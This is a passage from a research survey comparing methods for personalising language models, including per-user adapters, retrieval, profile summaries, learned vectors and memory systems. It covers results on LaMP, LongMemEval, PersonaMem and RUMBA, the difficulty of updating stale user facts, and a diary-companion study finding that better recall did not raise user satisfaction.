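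The Qwen results show that adapters beat two records found by keyword, but not that they beat text in general. Using the user's full history as text scored 0.575, slightly above trained adapters and half a point below generated ones, although it took over ten times as long per question. Generated adapters also depend on a written profile, so their success partly reflects how well the model summarised the person.

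The generated adapters' lead on the writing tasks comes mostly from tweet paraphrasing, where they scored 0.437 on ROUGE-L and trained adapters scored 0.305. On the other five tasks, both average about 0.205.

A film-tagging example shows how a trained adapter can go wrong. One person in the test often used tags such as "comedy" and "dark comedy". For a Spider-Man film, the adapter trained on this person's history chose "comedy". With retrieval or the profile summary, the model chose "based on a book", as it did without personalisation. The generated adapter chose "action", which was the person's own tag. One example proves little, but this is the mistake one would expect from a model that has learned how often a person uses each tag but not when to apply it.

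Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate personalisation on a scale of 1 to 5 for Reddit posts and for essays responding to news articles. Generated adapters scored highest, at 2.21 for posts and 2.03 for essays, compared with 1.71 and 1.86 for the unpersonalised model and 1.77 and 1.80 for a profile summary. On this scale 2 means minimal personalisation and 3 means basic, so even the best method achieved little more than minimal personalisation. The essay test had only ten users.

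### Concentrated and scattered histories

Both studies averaged over everyone, which hides differences between people. *Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a University of Houston study posted in October, found that the better route depends on how alike a person's records are. A person's history is concentrated if they tag almost nothing but science fiction films, and scattered if they tag every kind of film.

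To measure this, the software computes an embedding for each record and finds the centre of the densest group, which is the record whose fifth-nearest neighbour is closest. It then takes the cosine similarity of every record to that centre and calculates

S = s̄ + πh.

Here s̄ is the average similarity, π is the share of records that lie far below the rest (the outliers), and h is the gap between the median similarity and the fifth percentile. The second term keeps a few outliers from masking how similar the other records are. If s̄ is 0.74, 5% of records are outliers and h is 0.2, S is 0.75. Scores on LaMP ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

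PEFT Union RAG uses S to divide a person's history. It trains the adapter on the records nearest the centre, from 30% of records for the most scattered histories to 80% for the most concentrated, and keeps the rest in a search index. If a question is no farther from the centre than the outermost training record, the adapted model answers without searching. Otherwise, the software also retrieves records from the index.

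They used Llama 2 7B and, within each band of S, tested the ten people with the longest histories. These are the accuracies for film tagging in three of the nine bands:

| Concentration (S) | Adapter only | Retrieval only | Both on the full history | Split history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66–0.68 | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.74–0.76 | 55.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 66.9% |
| 0.82–0.84 | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

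Retrieval beat the adapter by nearly seven points for the most scattered people, while the adapter was slightly ahead for the most concentrated. Adding an adapter to retrieval made the results worse for the most scattered group. The pattern was the same for scholarly titles, but the gaps were much smaller, with adapters trailing by 2.0 ROUGE points in the lowest band and leading by 0.3 in the highest.

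The split-history column slightly overstates the method's performance, because Yang and colleagues tried nine proportions in each band and the table shows the best one. In a fairer test, they then fixed the proportions and applied them to four other LaMP tasks, where the split again beat the alternatives. The cut-off points don't carry over between embedding models. A group with S between 0.68 and 0.70 under one embedding model scored between 0.79 and 0.80 under another.

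Splitting the history also saves time, because many questions need no retrieved text. Searching one person's records is quick, but the retrieved text makes the prompt longer and slower to process. For a film tagger with S of 0.811, the adapter alone handled 84% of questions. The split method averaged 0.93 seconds per question, compared with 1.74 for using both routes on every question and 0.79 for using only the adapter. For a more scattered user, with S of 0.689, the adapter alone handled 35% of questions, and the split method averaged 1.41 seconds, compared with 1.75 for retrieval. Across the reported users, it cut response time by 14.4% to 46.6% compared with the most accurate alternative.

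Within a band of S, the Houston team found that the ranking of adapters, retrieval and the two combined stayed largely the same whether histories were long or short. This seems to contradict Salemi and Zamani on the importance of data, but the team chose people with long histories, averaging about 100 to 180 films each, so even the "short" histories were not very short. The two findings are compatible if an adapter needs a certain amount of data to work at all and then depends mainly on how consistent that data is, though neither study tested this directly.

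A general assistant's history is probably more scattered than anything in LaMP. Maya's emails to suppliers about late orders resemble one another, but her chats cover rental contracts, recipes and drug interactions. The closest test of this merged pairs of researchers whose papers formed two separate clusters and trained one adapter for both people. The split method still scored 1.2 to 2.2 ROUGE points higher than using both routes in full. However, the test covered only three pairs, all on scholarly titles, and combining two people who do the same task is a poor approximation of one person who does many different tasks.

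### Summaries and learned vectors

A profile summary reduces the computation needed to read a personal store, because the software prepares it once and reuses it for every question. Yoon and colleagues tested how much using a summary lowers output quality. They had the model compress each person's history, typically about 188 records, into a profile of around 250 tokens. The profile contained a description of the person's preferences, a few sample records, and rules such as "if the review mentions a defect but says it still works, score 3". The test covered 200 users for news categorisation and 200 for product ratings.

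For news, the profile reached 74.5% to 75.5% accuracy depending on the version, and five retrieved records reached 76.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For ratings, retrieval was much more accurate, with an MAE of 0.285 against 0.425 to 0.455 for the profiles. A short description can convey that someone files certain stories under politics, but it is harder to describe exactly how far one person's three stars differ from another's four, which real examples show directly.

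With a different user's profile, the model reached 66.5% accuracy on news, close to the 64.5% it reached with no profile, and its ratings got worse. The benefit of a profile therefore came almost entirely from having the right person's information, rather than from examples showing the model how the task works. Rewriting the profile several times to fix its errors brought no improvement after the first version.

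Putting a person's entire history in the prompt, about 18,800 tokens, did not always improve results. With the full history, the model scored 71.5% on news, lower than with either the profile or five retrieved records, and did about as well as with retrieval on ratings.

The finding on ratings has not held up elsewhere. Cao and colleagues also compared summaries with retrieval on product ratings, and the summary had a lower error, with an MAE of 0.304 against 0.375 for the best retrieval setting. Tan and colleagues got 0.371 with a summary plus two records and 0.553 with the two records alone. The studies used different models, summaries and test users, so they don't establish whether summaries or retrieval work better for ratings.

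Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their own method uses learned vectors instead of text or adapters, with eight for lasting preferences and eight drawn from past records. They also trained the base model on each task first. The table shows retrieval and summaries at their best settings for each task, and adapters without added text.

| Task | Retrieval | Summary | Trained adapter | Generated adapter | Learned vectors |
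|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.654 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.803 | 0.838 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.751 |
| Ratings (MAE, lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.219 |
| Scholarly titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.495 | 0.538 |

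The learned vectors came first on every task, but some of the leads are tiny. The citation test had 123 questions, so the gap between 0.732 and 0.724 is a single answer. The lead on film tags is much more reliable because it is based on 3,302 questions from 100 people. All these people were the most active in the dataset, averaging 960 past reviews each in the rating task, so they were the easiest to learn from.

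Removing parts of the system shows that different tasks depend on different information. Film-tagging accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.657 without the eight vectors for lasting preferences, but by only two points without the vectors drawn from past records. The record-based vectors mattered more for predicting ratings. Removing them raised the error from 0.170 to 0.241, while removing the lasting-preference vectors raised it only to 0.188. Cao's and Yoon's results both suggest that specific past ratings help a model predict the next one, though they differ on text summaries.

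Giving recent records extra weight also helped. When Cao and colleagues removed the penalties for old records, film-tagging accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.714. This is one of the few results on LaMP in which time matters, although it concerns preferences that drift slowly rather than facts that become false on one day.

The vectors add almost nothing to response time. Comparing a question with 1,000 stored records took about 1 millisecond, while the language model needed 108 milliseconds to produce its first token from a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3 4B, where the vectors scored better on 10 of 12 measures. For scholarly titles, two retrieved records gave better results.

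Combining methods did not always help. Adding one retrieved record to a trained adapter lowered film-tagging accuracy on Llama from 0.679 to 0.542. Salemi and Zamani had found that the combination was at worst about as good as retrieval alone. The most likely explanation is that a single badly chosen record can mislead a model that has already learned the person's habits, though Cao and colleagues did not test this.

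### Choosing records that help

Retrieval systems usually choose the records most similar to the question, but similar records aren't always useful. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for relaxing films for Friday night. A past request that also mentions Friday night closely matches the wording, but that time the person wanted suspense. An earlier request for something to unwind with shares fewer words but is a better guide to what the person wants now.

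Two records that are useful separately can also produce a worse answer together than one alone. In the same example, another record shows that the person once wanted a film suitable for young children. It fits the preference for light films, but adding it could push the model towards children's films when nobody has mentioned children that evening.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small ranking model to choose records by their effect on the answer. The ranking model gives each record a score f between 0 and 1, considering the other records as well as the question. The probability of choosing records p₁ to p_K in that order is

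P = ∏ₖ f(pₖ) / (S − f(p₁) − … − f(pₖ₋₁)),

where S is the sum of the scores of all the person's records. If three records have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of choosing the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. The chance of choosing them in the opposite order is 0.3 × 0.6/0.7, or about 0.26. The order counts because a language model may answer differently when the same records appear in a different sequence.

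During training, the system samples 32 selections for each question and gives each one to a language model with the question. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to what the person actually wrote, and training makes selections with higher rewards more likely. The language model's weights never change, and the ranking model learns from many people, so a new user needs no training run.

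The method beat the standard ways of choosing records on nine tasks, covering classification, ratings, and short and long writing. Together with the large gain from Salemi and Zamani's selector, this suggests that many comparisons have tested a weak form of retrieval. An adapter that beats two BM25 matches might not beat records a trained model has chosen for their usefulness.

### Users with little history

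Salemi and Zamani recommend retrieval for users about whom the system has little data (known as a cold start) and adapters for those with more. The trend in their results by history size supports this, but they did not test new users separately.

Cao and colleagues trained their system on half of the users and tested it on the other half, whose lasting-preference vectors they set to zero. The shared part of the system could still draw on these users' past records. On film tagging, the system reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the model without personalisation and 61.2% for retrieval combined with a summary. On scholarly titles, its ROUGE-L score was 0.535, compared with 0.480 and 0.485 for the same two baselines.

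The team then limited how many records the system could use. Film-tagging accuracy stayed between 62.6% and 62.9%, while scores for titles rose from 0.504 with the fewest records to 0.540 with more. Someone who has written only a few papers therefore gets some benefit at once, and more as their history grows.

Learning from other users makes this possible, and generated adapters have the same advantage. In Tan and colleagues' tests, they stayed competitive with trained adapters even for people with very short histories.

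The amount of history a system needs depends on the kind of information. Cao and colleagues found that updating a person's vectors from one or two examples could be unstable, and they suggest waiting until enough reliable interactions have accumulated. A stated fact can be used immediately. If Maya's first message to a new assistant says she is vegetarian, the system can put that sentence in the next prompt.

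## Recalling a user's facts and keeping them current

That sentence is easy to use on the first day, but two years later the assistant has to find it among hundreds of thousands of words. The assistant can read Maya's entire history each time (full-history prompting), search her original conversations, or search records that a language model wrote from them. Supporters of persistent memory mostly favor the written records, but in 2026 comparisons, these often worked less well than the original text.

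### What the benchmarks ask

Most of the comparisons use three sets of questions, all about conversations that language models generated.

LoCoMo consists of long social chats that span up to about 30 sessions. In *RUMBA*, Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) count 1,542 questions of five kinds in LoCoMo. Some can be answered from a single remark, some require combining several, and the rest test dates, common sense or resistance to trick questions. Each question is labeled with the sessions that contain the evidence.

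LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. Each question comes with a chat history of about half a million characters in the shorter version and about five million in the longer one. The questions cover what the user said, what the assistant said, preferences, facts scattered over several sessions, dates, and facts that have changed. Some are about things the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so.

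PersonaMem tests models on the histories of invented users whose preferences shift as their lives change. The histories run to roughly 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens. *TransMem* (2026) describes seven types of question, including ones about the user's latest preference, how a preference developed and why it changed. The model answers by picking from a list of possible replies.

These sample questions, written for Maya, imitate each style:

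| Benchmark | Sample question | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | "In which month did Maya get the keys to her flat?" | One remark and its date |
| LongMemEval | "Which city do I live in?" | The newer of two statements |
| PersonaMem | "Where should I have dinner?", with several replies to choose from | Her current city and diet, applied without a reminder |

In *When Memory Spans Months*, a post about its own rival benchmark, the company Genies reports that at most two earlier sessions are enough to answer 94% of LoCoMo's questions and about 85% of LongMemEval's. A system can therefore score well by finding one or two passages, without keeping an accurate account of the user over months.

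### Written records against the original text

*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of written records. It compares five memory systems with two retrieval agents, which search in several steps and decide what to look up, and with the paper's own system, Threader. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the records for systems that needed a language model to do so, and GPT-5-mini answered the questions for every system.

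| System | What it searches | LongMemEval | PersonaMem (589 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Written records | 57.2% | 48.7% |
| A-Mem | Written records | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| MemOS | Written records | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| MemU | Written records | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| EverMemOS | Written records | 84.8% | 65.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Retrieval agent | 75.0% | 59.4% |
| Self-RAG | Retrieval agent | 76.6% | 40.4% |
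| Threader | Original text, split by topic | 90.6% | 70.0% |

On LongMemEval, both retrieval agents beat four of the five memory systems. Self-RAG did much worse on PersonaMem, where it correctly answered only 6 of 129 questions about facts the user had shared. That is far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so it looks more like a fault in the set-up than a limit of searching raw text.

Threader stores conversations in their original wording, split into segments that each cover one topic. A small classifier makes the splits by judging whether each new exchange continues the current topic or starts another. The software then computes three embeddings per segment: one for the user's words, one for the assistant's, and one for both. Separate embeddings help because assistants write far more than users do, so a user's "I'm vegetarian" can have little effect on a single embedding that also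 covers a page of recipes.

To answer a question, it collects candidate segments by embedding and keyword search, then ranks each one by

score = α(m + βk) + (1 − α)c.

Here m is the average similarity between the question and the best-matching messages in the segment, k is a keyword score, and c is a cross-encoder's relevance score. The constants α and β set how much each part counts. The model receives the 12 highest-ranked segments for LongMemEval and the top 8 for PersonaMem.

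Cai and his co-authors evaluated their own system, and they trained its classifier on session boundaries from LongMemEval, which may have helped it on that benchmark. But the result doesn't depend on the classifier. When they replaced the topic segments with fixed 500-token chunks, well-ranked search over the original text still reached 85.6% accuracy, slightly above the best memory system.

Written memory is supposed to handle updated facts well, since a system can replace the old record. Threader answered 73 of the 78 update questions correctly, EverMemOS 69 and Mem0 56. When given both dated statements, GPT-5-mini could usually tell which was newer.

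Whether written records did better on preferences depended on the model reading them. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, MemOS answered all 30 of LongMemEval's preference questions correctly, EverMemOS 27 and Threader 19. With GPT-5-mini, Threader got 29. The larger model could work out preferences from the raw conversation, but the smaller one needed them worked out in advance.

In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on questions about a user's history. They followed 20 simulated users through 25 sessions each, some of which only tested memory. An assistant with the whole history in its prompt succeeded on 30.7% of these. Keyword search succeeded on 22.1% and embedding search on 20.7%, compared with 7.1% for A-Mem, 3.6% for MemOS, 2.1% for Mem0 and 1.4% for Zep.

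Their other sessions asked the assistant to use the memory, for example to carry out a task in an application, and the ranking of the methods changed. MemOS succeeded on 19.1% of the application tasks and Zep on 18.4%, against 16.1% for embedding search and 15.1% for keyword search. Full history was still the best of these five, at 21.5%. An extracted record may lack the detail needed to answer a direct question and still be enough to act on, but every method failed on most of these tasks.

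### When reading everything is enough

RUMBA, a benchmark in Russian with an English translation, includes full-history prompting, which the Threader comparison and most others omit. Its 85 dialogues average about 340,000 characters. People wrote the user's side of each conversation, and GigaChat, a Russian model, replied.

Shevtsova and her co-authors gave GPT-4.1-mini either the full dialogue or ten retrieved items. Because the same model answered throughout, the differences come from what it read.

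| What GPT-4.1-mini read | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.1% | 62.9% |
| Ten passages of original text | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| Records from MemOS | 66.8% | 70.0% |
| Records from Cortex | 68.2% | 55.8% |
| Records from Mem0 | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Records from Graphiti, the open-source version of Zep | 42.7% | 45.1% |

Shevtsova and colleagues report that plain search over the original text beat full history by nearly nine points in Russian, while its smaller lead in English was not statistically significant. Full history beat the average of the retrieval group by 4.3 points in Russian and 8.6 in English. That average is misleading because it combines systems that did much better than full history with others that did much worse, including a version of Mem0 that stored no dates and scored about 35%.

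Stronger models that read the full histories outscored every memory system in the test. GPT-5.4 scored 83.6% in Russian and 84.0% in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.6% and 82.0%, while no memory system scored above 70%. But the memory systems all used the weaker GPT-4.1-mini to answer, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.4 would score even higher with ten well-chosen passages instead of the full histories.

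For Maya, a longer context is enough if her history fits in the window and the model reads it well, and neither condition is unusual now. A longer context is less reliable when the answer is spread across sessions. In RUMBA, both full-history prompting and retrieval scored 21 to 23 points lower on questions that drew on several sessions than on single-session ones. Scores also fell when the model had to work out a time from an indirect reference, such as "the week after I moved", instead of reading it directly. The drop was about 30 points for full-history models and about 20 for retrieval.

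### How compression loses the answer

A system that writes records has to select what to save before the user asks a question. If Maya asks for a restaurant in Porto and the assistant suggests three, an extractor that looks for facts about her may save "interested in restaurants in Porto" and drop the names, so the system can't answer when she later asks for the name of the second one. This is probably why Mem0 correctly answered only 43% of LongMemEval's questions about what the assistant had said, while Self-RAG, which searched the conversation itself, answered 96%.

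Cai and his colleagues joined LongMemEval sessions to imitate long chats that move between topics. As the sessions grew, Mem0 answered less accurately and wrote fewer records containing less text. Much of the evidence was missing or incomplete in the records before any search began, so a better search could not have recovered it.

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) measured the loss from summarising by comparing five memory strategies on 491 questions from three datasets, all answered by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main measure was the share of relevant sessions that appeared among the first five retrieved items. On LoCoMo, where the answer lies many sessions back, embedding search scored 0.573, summaries 0.005, an entity graph 0.001, and a window of recent messages zero. On a dataset of shorter chats, averaging five sessions, summaries scored 0.766 and embedding search 0.864.

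The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. LoCoMo messages average about 20 tokens in Cherif's data, so five of them should total about 100. Yet he reports an average of over 5,000 tokens for embedding search across the three datasets, which he attributes to long LoCoMo messages. The search may therefore have returned much larger pieces of conversation than he describes, which would make it easier to include the right session. The same small model also wrote the summaries, condensing eight turns at a time, and a better model would lose less information. Even with embedding search, the model's answers to LoCoMo questions overlapped little with the reference answers (an F1 score of 0.112), so finding the passage was only part of the problem. Cherif did not test full-history prompting.

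PERMA, a benchmark with ten invented users whose preferences emerge gradually, gives the best case for records. Liu and colleagues test each user at three points: before any relevant conversation, immediately after the last one, and again after many unrelated sessions. The first test shows what the model would guess about anyone, and the drop in score between the last two shows how much it forgot. The questions never mention the preference being tested. In the interactive version, a simulated user rejects unsuitable answers and explains what was wrong, for up to ten turns. This distinguishes systems with slightly poor memory, which recover after one correction, from those with bad memory, which don't.

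Linked records did better than raw search on these tasks, which is consistent with Threader's results. A question such as "what did I say about the clause in my contract?" can be answered from one passage, but a scattered preference has to be pieced together from several. The sensible design stores both the records and the raw conversation, as RecMem does, and uses the records to find or summarise what the conversation contains.

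### When the user states the change

A search can put an outdated fact such as "lives in Leeds" into the prompt. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, checked prompts for such errors before any model answered. When their system did not resolve updates, 70.3% of prompts contained a value that a later one had replaced. They gave each fact a slot for one person and one attribute, such as Maya's home city, and put only the slot's active value in the prompt. When revisions were filed in the correct slots, the stale values disappeared.

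When every search method used this cleaned store and knew which person a question concerned, keyword search matched Deng and Sinchaisri's own ranking method within a margin of 0.02. Most of the benefit came from how they built the store. They acknowledge that the hard part is deciding which slot a revision belongs to, as with Maya's remark about the keys.

Leaving old values in the prompt matters more for weak models. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested a small model on 1,200 dialogues in which a user set a preference and then explicitly replaced it. Accuracy fell from 47.1% with one old value to 31.7% with six. With one replacement, the model got 88 of 120 right when the user didn't mention the old value again, but 25 of 120 when the user later said they were still thinking about the old value while comparing options. Some people would also hesitate over that remark, and the test has no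 human baseline.

A more detailed record can prevent some of these errors. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives each memory fields for the situations in which a preference applies, whether a newer one has replaced it, and whether the user has withdrawn it. In a test of ten memories per case, the model respected the limits of a conditional preference ten times out of ten with these fields, compared with seven with plain records. But when the user had withdrawn a preference, the model gave only one correct answer, although all ten records correctly marked the withdrawal.

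### When the user only implies it

More often, people mention a new job, an illness or a set of keys, and expect the listener to work out the rest.

A study of nine models on 27,720 items reportedly found that current models are very bad at updating a user's facts when an event only implies a change. The only available source for its figures is Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026). Barlark is a satirical site, and the article's byline is Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the numbers need checking against the study itself before anyone relies on them. According to the article, the models followed changes almost perfectly when users stated them outright, but got only 2.2% to 13.3% right when the changes were implied. People got 93.3% of the implied changes right, and 90.0% on the least ambiguous items.

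The models did significantly worse than chance because they consistently chose the old preference. A model that had lost the relevant information would guess, and would sometimes be right. A search that found only the old statement would produce the same pattern, but according to Barlark the researchers checked and ruled out a failure to find information in a long context.

If that is right, better retrieval would help little. Suppose a system puts both the old preference and the later event in the prompt with probability r, and the model then draws the right conclusion with probability c. When the event is missing, nothing in the prompt shows that the old preference has changed, so accuracy is roughly r × c. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.13, accuracy is about 10%, and perfect retrieval would raise it only to 13%.

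Systems can have access to newer information about a user and still fail to work out what is currently true. *TRACE* (2026) describes a simulated user who first prefers familiar places and predictable outings, then later talks about wandering through unknown neighbourhoods without a plan. When a cousin proposes a six-hour guided tour with a fixed schedule, the system retrieves both the old preference and the later behaviour, but it doesn't mark the old preference as outdated and still relies on it when giving advice. *P-ContextBench* (2026), which draws on personal data from several apps, found that models often detected a change but could not reconstruct the user's full new situation.

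According to Barlark, extra computing time did not solve the problem either, and models whose written reasoning correctly explained what the event meant were no more likely to act on it. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points, although this also had a drawback. This large gain suggests that the models can make the inference but the wording of the task discourages them from using it. The low scores may therefore exaggerate how often an assistant would fail Maya in a normal chat.

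Some systems now make the inference a separate step. *QUMem* runs three agents in sequence when a question arrives. The first lists what needs checking, which for Maya's dinner would include whether her home or diet has changed. The second turns that list into searches of her stored facts, preferences and general tendencies. The third reads the results together in chronological order and writes a statement of her current situation. The answering model receives this statement instead of the separate search results.

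On PersonaMem, with GPT-4o-mini answering, QUMem scored 61.0% across all three history lengths, against 53.0% for Mem0, 43.3% for Zep and 42.4% for A-Mem. It led Mem0 by 17 points on questions that applied known preferences to a new situation but by only 3.4 on identifying the latest preference, so the extra step helped more with using what the system knew about a user than with keeping it current. QUMem's score also fell from 66.4% on the shortest histories to 56.2% on the longest. Its designers have not reported results on the 27,720 items, and its last step could still have the problem Barlark describes, where a model ignores a correct conclusion it has been given.

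A system can also infer too much, since Maya may have rented the flat only for the summer. In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues test for this middle state, in which an old answer has become uncertain and nothing has yet replaced it. They also test whether a system recognizes how a change affects the facts that depend on it. If Maya has moved to Porto, her dentist in Leeds is no longer a sensible suggestion, even though she never said she had changed dentists. Earlier benchmarks mostly change one isolated fact at a time. When a system can't tell whether Maya has moved, it could ask her.

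### How far to trust the scores

Conversations written by language models are tidier than real ones, and a model may find text by a similar model easier to interpret. The failure to update could be milder in real chats, where a person who has moved tends to mention it repeatedly, or worse, because people are vaguer than scripted characters. *RealCompanion* (2026), which uses real long-running conversations, notes that the designers of one synthetic benchmark leave this question open. RUMBA's human-written messages are an improvement, but paid contributors composed them over 20 working days. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) goes further, testing 54 models on records of the daily lives of 42 real users.

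Grading is a bigger source of error than it appears. In one HabitusMem test, a user who had said they liked jasmine tea asked about it as a present for their sister. All ten memories recorded the gift correctly, but a Qwen grading model accepted only one of them, while a DeepSeek model accepted nine. RUMBA used different graders for Russian and English, so the grader, as well as translation and search, may have contributed to Cortex's fall from 68.2% to 55.8% between the languages. PersonaMem avoids the problem by using multiple-choice answers, but it therefore doesn't test what a model would write on its own.

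Results may also depend on who runs the test. Threader and QUMem both evaluated Mem0 and A-Mem on what appear to be the same 589 PersonaMem questions, those with the shortest histories. In QUMem's comparison, with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 beat A-Mem by 60.1% to 45.8%. In Threader's, with GPT-5-mini, A-Mem beat Mem0 by 60.8% to 48.7%. The answering models and settings differed, so neither team necessarily made a mistake, but each team's own system finished first in its comparison. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory and MemTensor's part in PERMA raise the same concern.

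Two studies with no memory product to promote are consistent with the general picture. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models as AI companions over 2,008 simulated conversations. The models' recall of the user's situation stayed close to chance on four-option questions, and none of the memory settings consistently fixed this. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest models hit a ceiling when updating memories, and that explicit memory improved recall but did not reliably make answers fit the user's preferences better.

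### The missing test of per-user weights

None of these comparisons includes an adapter trained on one user. The adapter studies used LaMP, which tests habits, while the memory studies used LongMemEval, LoCoMo and PersonaMem, which test facts and changes.

The closest attempt is *MemFold* (2026), which trains a model to compress a long history into a small set of learned vectors and evaluates it on PersonaMem and LongMemEval. The vectors replace text in the prompt, as in the eight-vector method, and the user's details never enter the model's weights.

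Researchers could easily test this directly by training an adapter on each LongMemEval history up to the date of the question, then asking the 78 update questions and the questions with no answer. The experiments on changed facts suggest that an adapter would do poorly on both, since models trained on a new answer often still confirmed the old one. But those experiments trained a whole model on invented facts, and a small adapter trained on dated conversations might behave differently.

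## Whether remembering more serves the user

Even that test would measure only recall. The comparisons so far assume that a system serves people better when it answers more questions about their past. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested this with real users and found that recall could more than triple while their satisfaction stayed the same.

### Four months with a diary companion

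From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with "Luke", a companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. They wrote about whatever they liked, for at least an hour and around 2,000 words a month, and rated each session from 1 to 7. The study produced 1,872 sessions.

For each session, the software picked one of seven memory conditions at random. Luke always received a summary of up to 150 words of earlier conversations. In one condition he received nothing else. In three others, the prompt also contained the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's past messages with their replies, as ranked by a small model trained on people's judgements of importance. In the last three, a search chose ten past messages from the same 10%, 50% or 100%.

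The team measured recall by running these seven set-ups on three existing benchmarks, including LoCoMo. The table gives satisfaction in standard deviations from each person's own average, so generous raters don't distort the comparison.

| Added to the summary | Recall accuracy | Satisfaction | Input tokens, relative to summary only | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% | +0.02 | 1.0× | 1.93 s |
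| Top 10% of past messages | 40.4% | +0.05 | 2.9× | 2.00 s |
| Top 50% | 65.9% | +0.02 | 11.9× | 2.52 s |
| Full history | 70.1% | −0.04 | 22.0× | 3.27 s |
| Search over the top 10% | 40.6% | +0.04 | 2.3× | 2.03 s |
| Search over the top 50% | 61.0% | −0.04 | 2.5× | 2.03 s |
| Search over everything | 63.7% | −0.02 | 2.1× | 2.13 s |

Average satisfaction in every condition was less than 0.06 standard deviations from the average with the summary alone. Full history used 22 times as many input tokens as the summary, and its input per session grew 5.8-fold between the first month and the fourth. Searching everything recalled nearly as much as full history while using about a tenth of the tokens.

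The satisfaction figures cover 1,270 sessions from 29 users. The team left out 11 others, nine of whom gave almost the same rating every time. With that much data, the study had an 84.5% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations but only a 20.9% chance of detecting one of 0.1, so it could have missed a small benefit.

In the study, adding more to a short summary made no measurable difference to people chatting with a diary companion. Every condition included a summary, so this doesn't show that memory is useless. Of the 40 participants, 37 were women, and the companion ran on one small model. Someone who asks an assistant to book restaurants or draft letters might care more about recall.

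### When users referred to the past

Memory may have made little difference because it seldom came up. A language model searched the transcripts for moments when either side referred to an earlier conversation, and people checked the results. They confirmed 147 such moments, in about 3.5% of sessions. The true figure is probably higher, because the search relied on explicit phrases such as "as I mentioned before". The search would have missed Maya's dinner question, which depends on what she has said before but doesn't refer to it.

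In 72 of these moments, the user brought up the past. Ten of the messages asked whether Luke remembered something, and the other 62 mentioned an earlier topic again. Sumida and colleagues wrote 316 factual questions about the earlier conversations behind these messages. Using the same context for both tests, they asked the model the questions directly, then gave it the user's actual message and checked whether its reply mentioned the same facts.

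In one case, the user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended a few days before. Luke had suggested Bruno Mars for something upbeat, and Ryuichi Sakamoto, Hikaru Utada, Yumi Matsutoya and Haruka Nakamura for something calm. With the full history in its prompt, the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and that it hoped the music would bring some comfort while the user's child rested, but it named no artist. When asked directly which artists Luke had recommended, the same model listed all five.

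Across the 72 moments, the model with full history answered 78.8% of the direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the facts in its replies. This 71-point gap exaggerates the problem, because Luke's instructions were to aim for one or two sentences, and a friend in the same position would probably name one artist, not all five. The team's example of an ideal reply names only Sakamoto.

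A looser, fairer measure used a second language model to judge whether each reply showed any memory of the topic. With the summary alone, 23.6% of replies did, compared with 22.2% with the full history. Accuracy on direct questions rose from 44.9% with the summary to 78.8% with the full history. The additional text helped the model answer questions but did not make it more likely to bring up information from memory.

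The team also sorted the 72 full-history replies by how they handled the earlier conversation. About 39% offered generic sympathy, 26% recalled only the gist, and 24% invented details. Six replies, or 8%, recalled the details correctly, and in the other two Luke said he didn't remember.

### Getting the model to use what it has

A stronger model does better. With full history, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the topic in 52.1% of replies and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more history, although both answered many more of the direct questions.

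With GPT-4.1-mini still writing the replies, memory software also raised the share that showed memory, to 58.3% with Mem0 and 56.9% with Letta, the current version of MemGPT. Yet Mem0 answered only 41.5% of the direct questions, fewer than the summary alone. A short list of notes may be easier for a small model to use in a reply than a long transcript, even when the list contains less.

However, the judge seems to have given some credit for phrases like "I remember you said". Adding one line that told the model to mention remembered details raised the summary-only score by 16.4 points, even though the summary contained few of those details. Some of Mem0's gain may also come from such phrases, since its replies mentioned only 7.3% of the specific facts.

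In another attempt, the model first listed relevant details from the history, then wrote the reply in a second call with that list in its prompt. The list contained the right facts in 48 cases, but 37 of those replies left them out. Better search would not have fixed those 37 replies, because the facts were already in the prompt.

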